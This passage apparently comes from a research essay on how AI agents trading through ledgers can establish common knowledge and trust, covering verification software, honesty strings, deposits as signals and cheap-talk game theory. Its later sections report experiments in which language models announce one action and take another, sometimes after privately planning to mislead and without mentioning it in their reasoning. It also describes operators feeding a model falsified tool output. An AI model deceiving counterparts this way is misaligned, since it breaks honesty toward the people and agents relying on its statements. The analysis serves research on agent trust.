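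All six checks need trusted software. A language model cannot reliably compute hashes and signatures by itself, so it has to call a program that returns "valid" or "invalid". The result is again just text from a tool, and the operator could install a program that always returns "valid". The model could check that program with another tool, but the operator could have tampered with that tool too.

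It is better if the program that holds the buyer's keys, not the model, runs the checks and refuses to sign a payment when any of them fails. AP2 similarly requires all verification to happen in deterministic code, even if a language model handles the conversation. A deceived model then cannot make a payment that fails the checks. If the program is sound, the agent as a whole knows that the deposit was in place at the last block it checked, whatever text the model has seen. The seller could use attestation to confirm that the buyer runs this program, and would then have better evidence about the buyer's checks than the buyer's own model has.

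*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes keeping signed records of what an agent read, what it was allowed to do and what it did. An auditor could later use these to find out whether somebody had shown the agent a false ledger. The records are reliable only if nobody has stolen the recorder's key, no action bypasses the log and the recorder's clock never runs backwards.

### From a published entry to joint awareness

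Even if the seller's promise and deposit are on the ledger and would pass every check, they are not yet a public announcement. Halpern and Pass's theorem covers participants that keep their own copies of the ledger up to date, but many agents look something up only when they need it. The buyer may not have looked, and if it has, the seller doesn't know, because reading leaves no trace on the ledger. A buyer that did look may since have restarted without its memory and no longer have any record of the promise.

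The two agents can repair this with one jointly signed entry:

1. The seller posts its promise and deposit under trade number 17, and they appear in block 500.
2. The buyer's software runs the checks and signs this text: "I have checked the promise and deposit for trade 17. The trade is on if this text, with both our signatures, is on the ledger by block 520." It sends the signed text to the seller.
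3. The seller signs the same text and posts it with both signatures.
4. Both agents follow the ledger until block 520 is deep enough to be settled. If the joint entry is there, they trade. If not, the deal is off.
5. Before every action, each agent's software searches the ledger for open trades under its own key and gives the results to the model.

The joint entry shows each agent that the other's software has processed the promise. Neither agent has to confirm receipt, because the ledger delivers the entry to both within Δ. This ends the chain of confirmations that kept the two generals from coordinating. If it is common knowledge that both agents run software that follows steps 4 and 5, the joint entry becomes Δ-common knowledge. Step 5 also lets an agent that has lost its memory recover the promise if it still has its key.

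The repair works only if both agents stay connected. If the network can cut the buyer off indefinitely after step 2, the generals' problem returns, because the seller cannot tell whether the buyer has seen the joint entry. The seller also gets a free option, since it can hold the buyer's signature until block 520 and drop the deal if a better one appears. The signatures show that each agent's software processed the text, but not that both models interpret "full dataset" the same way.

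### When people and models read the same entry

A person usually sees a ledger through a website or a wallet app, and depends on it much as a model depends on its tool. Even when the display is correct, the person may not understand what an entry does. Suppose a person and an AI agent look together at an entry labelled "Deposit locked", but the contract's code lets an administrator withdraw the money. Only the agent can read the code, so they have common knowledge that the entry exists but not of what it does. If the agent explains the code, the person has to trust the explanation.

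AP2 deals with a simpler case of this problem. Before a user leaves an agent to shop alone, the agent must repeat back what it thinks the user wants, and the user must approve it. This can expose a misunderstanding, but only about the terms the user reads.

A model may understand the code and still not know whether the situation is real. Developers test models with invented people, documents and payments, so a message such as "We have put $1,000 in an account for you to direct" may look the same whether it is a test or a real offer. Suppose it is common knowledge that the model assigns a 30 per cent probability to any such offer being a test. It can then be at most common 0.7-belief that an offer is sincere, even if the developer has set the money aside.

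Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (2025) proposes that developers use an "honesty string", a fixed piece of text that a developer promises never to attach to a false statement. The developer would have to teach its models about this promise in training and stop other people from using the string. Several objections apply:

- **Other people could copy the string.** A developer can filter it out of users' messages on its own service, but not on a computer where somebody else runs the model. A digital signature would be much harder to fake, but the model would again have to rely on a tool to check it.
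- **The developer controls what the model learns.** It could train a model to believe in a record of honesty that does not exist. A public log of every marked statement would let outsiders catch the developer lying, and later models might learn of this from news reports in their training data. The model that receives the statement can read the log only through its tools.
- **A sincere promise can still fail.** The developer may run out of money, or new managers may decide not to pay.
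- **The string would make testing harder.** If developers attach it to most real offers, a model can infer from its absence that an offer is probably a test. The developer also cannot use invented offers to find out how a model responds to the string, because those would break the promise. It can make real offers instead, but then it has to keep them.

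## Why a known commitment is not knowledge of the agent

Suppose the seller has locked a deposit of 3 in a contract that nobody can change, and every check on it succeeds. The two agents then have common knowledge of the deposit, subject to the ledger's delays. The buyer wants to conclude that the data will arrive.

### From a deposit to a delivery

The argument the buyer needs is this:

1. It is common knowledge that the seller has posted a deposit of 3.
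2. It is common knowledge that the seller loses the deposit if it cheats.
3. The seller prefers keeping the deposit to whatever cheating would bring.
4. So the seller will perform.

The ledger is evidence that the deposit exists, and the contract's code, if the oracle is accurate, is evidence that a cheater loses it. Neither is evidence of what the seller prefers. The deposit is 3, but how much 3 matters to the seller depends on its instructions, its other deals and whatever else it is pursuing. The payoff table lists the gain from cheating as 2, but the buyer has only assumed that the table is right.

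The claim about preferences also assumes that the seller can deliver what it promised and that it acts on its preferences. A seller that wants to keep its deposit will still lose it if it never had the dataset. In CT-Bench, some language models broke promises only because they had run out of the right chips.

Delivery can be common knowledge in advance only if the seller's preference is too. The buyer can decide whether to pay first without that common knowledge. If it pays, it gets 3 when the data arrive and 0 when they don't. It can get 1 without an honest trade, so paying is worthwhile if the chance of delivery is above one third. But the buyer has to estimate that chance from evidence about the seller, which the deposit alone does not provide.

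A device that blocks forbidden actions, like the Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, works regardless of what the seller wants, but it covers only the actions that pass through it. For example, it can block a file with the wrong fingerprint, but it cannot make an idle seller deliver or stop the seller's principal from emailing the right file to the buyer's competitor from another computer.

### Four sellers with the same deposit

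Four very different sellers could have identical entries on the ledger.

One seller delivers the full dataset in 20 minutes and gets its deposit back. It then tells the buyer's competitor what the buyer bought, and the competitor works out which product the buyer is developing. The argument's premises and conclusion were all true. But the buyer had also assumed that a seller that keeps the contract won't harm the buyer, which does not follow.

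Another seller's principal replaces the model after the deposit is in place. The key, the promise and the deposit stay the same. If the new model knows about the deposit and cares about the principal's money, it has the same reason to deliver as the old one. But the buyer's other evidence, such as an audit or a long record of kept promises, is about the old model. A certificate for the weights would reveal the change only if the buyer asked for a new certificate.

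A seller may also plan to forfeit, either before posting the deposit or long afterwards, for instance because a rival of the buyer has offered it a large enough bribe to send junk. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) defines a "utilitarian intention", which binds an agent to an act only as long as the act's utility stays at or above some threshold. Suppose a seller intends to deliver if delivery is worth at least 2 to it. When it signs, delivery is worth 3, and the intention is genuine. Then an unexpected cost of 1.5 reduces the value of delivery to 1.5, and the intention lapses. The seller sends junk because doing so leaves it with 2, even after losing the deposit.

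After 100 trades with deposits, a seller that would have delivered without one has the same record as a seller that delivers only to get its deposit back. If a buyer then stops asking for deposits, those trades don't show whether the seller will still deliver. The buyer could first try a few small trades without a deposit, but a seller that hopes for larger trades later has a reason to deliver in the small ones.

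### What the choice to post a deposit reveals

The seller's decision to post a deposit is itself evidence if reliable and unreliable sellers decide differently. Suppose the buyer thinks a seller is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that 90 per cent of reliable sellers post a deposit but only 30 per cent of unreliable ones do. After seeing a deposit, the buyer should put the chance of reliability at

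$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3}=0.75$$

If the seller posts nothing, the chance that it is reliable falls to 12.5 per cent. If both kinds of seller post 90 per cent of the time, the buyer learns nothing, and the chance stays at 50 per cent whether or not the seller posts. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one seller in ten is reliable, a deposit at the first pair of rates raises the chance from 10 to 25 per cent.

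Economists call this signalling. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) traces the idea to Spence and summarises it as an informed agent revealing its "type" by taking a costly action. The action has to cost one type more than the other. Suppose a seller has no dataset and can only send junk. If a deposit *d* persuades the buyer to pay, this seller gets 5 − *d* by posting it and 1 by staying out, so it posts any deposit below 4. A seller that has the data delivers it if the deposit is above 2. A deposit of 3 therefore makes a seller with the data deliver, but doesn't keep out a seller without it.

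The rates can also change over time. When buyers start to trust sellers who post deposits, unreliable sellers have more to gain by posting one. If the marketplace makes deposits compulsory, they no longer help buyers tell reliable sellers from unreliable ones, although they still discourage cheating.

### Why an announced plan may carry no information

An announcement costs nothing, so it is a weaker signal than a deposit. Aumann (1990) argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* that an announcement can be worthless even when both sides would gain by keeping to what they announced. In his game, retold here with the buyer and the seller, each agent either joins a shared project or works alone. The buyer's payoff comes first.

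| | Seller joins | Seller works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer joins | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Buyer works alone | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

When both agents join or both work alone, neither gains by being the only one to switch. Joining is risky because it is the better choice only if the other agent joins with a probability above 7/8. The seller wants the buyer to join whatever the seller itself plans to do, because the buyer's joining raises the seller's payoff from 0 to 9 if the seller joins and from 7 to 8 if it works alone. The seller would therefore say "I will join" in either case. Aumann concluded that an agreement to join "conveys no information about what the players will do".

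Talk can be informative when the speaker wants the listener to believe a statement only if it is true. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who would be bored in an easy job if her ability is high and overwhelmed in a hard one if it is low. She has no reason to lie. If she instead wanted the hard job whatever her ability, the employer would learn nothing from her claim.

Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument forceful but suspected that talk would work in his game anyway. If a seller expects the buyer to believe it, the seller gets 9 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it. This reasoning does not apply to the data trade, where a seller does better by cheating a buyer that believes it.

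Experiments with people support both sides to some extent. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play three versions of Aumann's game. When one player in each pair sent a written message before choosing, that player announced the cooperative choice 95 per cent of the time and then made it in 94 per cent of those cases. Without messages, players cooperated only 29 to 40 per cent of the time. When senders had to choose before writing, their behaviour was closer to Aumann's prediction. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, 79 per cent of senders announced cooperation, but only about one in ten of those followed through.

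Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, let both players send messages and found support for Aumann. Charness reports that their players cooperated only 50 per cent of the time after both had announced cooperation. The figure was 96 per cent in a similar game where a player who makes the safe choice gains nothing from the other's cooperation, and so has no reason to mislead.

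### What language models announce and what they do

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models, most of them now old, choose an action and then write a free message to the other player. One of the games resembled Aumann's, except that the safe option's payoff did not depend on the other player's choice. Models misstated their own choice in about 12 per cent of that game's trials. In 244 trials they took the safe option and announced the cooperative one, and in 66 they did the reverse. This imbalance fits Aumann's argument, although the models gained nothing in this game by misleading the other player. In a game of pure conflict, 11 of the 18 models misstated their choice more often when the message could still influence the other player than when it came too late.

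In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six games in which members of a group can each gain at the others' expense or fail to coordinate. They told each model what it and the others had announced before it made a single choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, with rates from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke their announcements in 73 per cent of cases where they could gain by doing so without hurting the group, and in 38 per cent of cases where the gain came at the group's expense. In most cases, the models' written reasoning did not mention that they were breaking an announcement.

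These figures probably overstate how often models break promises they make themselves. The researchers assigned the announcements, so a model that broke one might have been correcting a choice it would never have announced. The prompt also told models to maximise their payout.

In the other experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five copies of one model played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game:

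| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 kept all its announcements in one game, but a buyer that relied on that record would have badly misjudged it in another. Where models broke their announcements most often, more than 90 per cent of the broken announcements followed a private plan to announce one thing and do another. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

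A broken announcement does not always harm anyone. In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each gains by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do. The copies of Llama announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, while the copies of GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one.

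Agents that announce their choices honestly do not always cooperate either. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the dining game together, both usually announced the cheap dish in the first round but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still got 2 each. One Llama agent playing with four Claude agents acted on their announcements and averaged 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62.

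The same words can also precede different actions. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told four models how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had supposedly ended, let each apologise to a copy of itself, and then had both copies choose again. After cheating a cooperative partner and apologising, Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 99 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 96 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 73 per cent and Mistral Large 3 48 per cent. After both copies had cheated, Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it apologised (49 per cent) than if it didn't (94 per cent). The models chose when to apologise, so these differences don't show that apologising changed what they did.

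Free messages still affect behaviour. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games between copies of four small models. When the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each choice, they changed their action between rounds 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent without them. The share of rounds in which both cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. The experiment compared games with and without messages, so it does not show whether the agents did what they had said.

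None of these experiments included a deposit or tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Intentions or public commitments

Designers of agent languages have disagreed about whether a promise should be defined by the intention behind it. A standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002) defines messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions. To "inform" the buyer of something, the seller must believe it, intend the buyer to believe it too, and not think that the buyer already does. To "agree" to deliver is to inform the buyer that one intends to deliver. A seller that follows the standard therefore agrees only when it intends to deliver, so the buyer could infer that intention from the message. This inference takes the same shortcut as treating an agent's statement of φ as "the agent knows φ".

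The buyer would first have to know that the seller follows the standard. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, asks for definitions that let an independent observer determine whether an agent conforms. An observer can't easily check conformance to FIPA's definitions, because two sellers can send the same message even if only one intends to deliver. Singh (1999) argues that definitions based on beliefs and intentions don't suit agents built by different people in different ways, since there is no uniform method for determining what such agents believe or intend.

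Singh proposed defining messages by the social commitments they create. On this view, "I will deliver within an hour" commits the seller to the buyer, whatever the seller was thinking. An observer can check an hour later whether the seller delivered. Ledgers suit this approach because they record who promised what and when. But a buyer can know what would count as a breach without knowing whether the seller will deliver, so a buyer deciding whether to pay still has to judge the seller.

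The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are useful for prediction because they are more than strong desires. A person who intends to fly to Boston on Friday treats the question as settled, makes other plans around the trip and does not reconsider without a good reason. A seller with such an intention would deliver even if a slightly better offer arrived. A seller that reconsiders at every new offer needs a deposit large enough to outweigh each offer before a buyer can count on delivery.

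In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque expressed this idea in formal logic. An agent in their theory keeps a goal until it believes that the goal has been achieved or is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer applies. They use a household robot to show why commitments are hard to specify. The first version agrees to fetch a beer and then decides to do something else. The second brings the beer even after its owner says not to bother. The third is designed to drop commitments that have become impossible, so it smashes the last bottle and leaves. It has followed its specification exactly, like the seller that keeps every clause of its contract but does harm that the contract doesn't cover.

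### Cooperation without knowing intentions

Someone might object that the buyer doesn't need to know what the seller intends. People have traded with strangers under contracts for centuries, relying instead on courts, deposits and the other side's wish to stay in business, and accepting occasional losses. By the earlier calculation, the buyer can also trade profitably when the seller is far from certain to deliver.

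This is a good answer when the contract covers everything the buyer cares about. If the buyer wants a file with a known fingerprint, and the contract exchanges that file for payment in a single step, the seller's intentions hardly matter.

Most contracts cover less than that. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls the ideal a "complete contingent contract", which specifies what each side must do in every circumstance. Even 20 circumstances that may or may not arise have more than a million combinations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, conclude that contracts between people are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. These contracts work because people fill the gaps using structure outside the contract, such as law and shared norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such a contract to the reward function a designer gives an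 AI system, which also leaves out much of what people want.

The history of human contracts is therefore a weaker guide to AI agents than it first seems, because those contracts had this outside structure to rely on. Suppose a contract requires the seller to deliver a file with a certain fingerprint, and the file is encrypted. A human supplier would normally hand over the password without being asked, and would expect a court to require it. A smart contract compares the fingerprints and releases the payment if they match. Whether an AI seller then supplies the password depends on how it handles matters the contract leaves out. CT-Bench suggests that models may handle them badly, since players with incomplete contracts often refused further deals because they already had a contract.

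Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could fill such gaps the way people do. If a seller's agent could do this reliably, the buyer could safely sign a shorter contract. But the buyer would first need evidence that the agent can and will do this, and a deposit provides no evidence of either.
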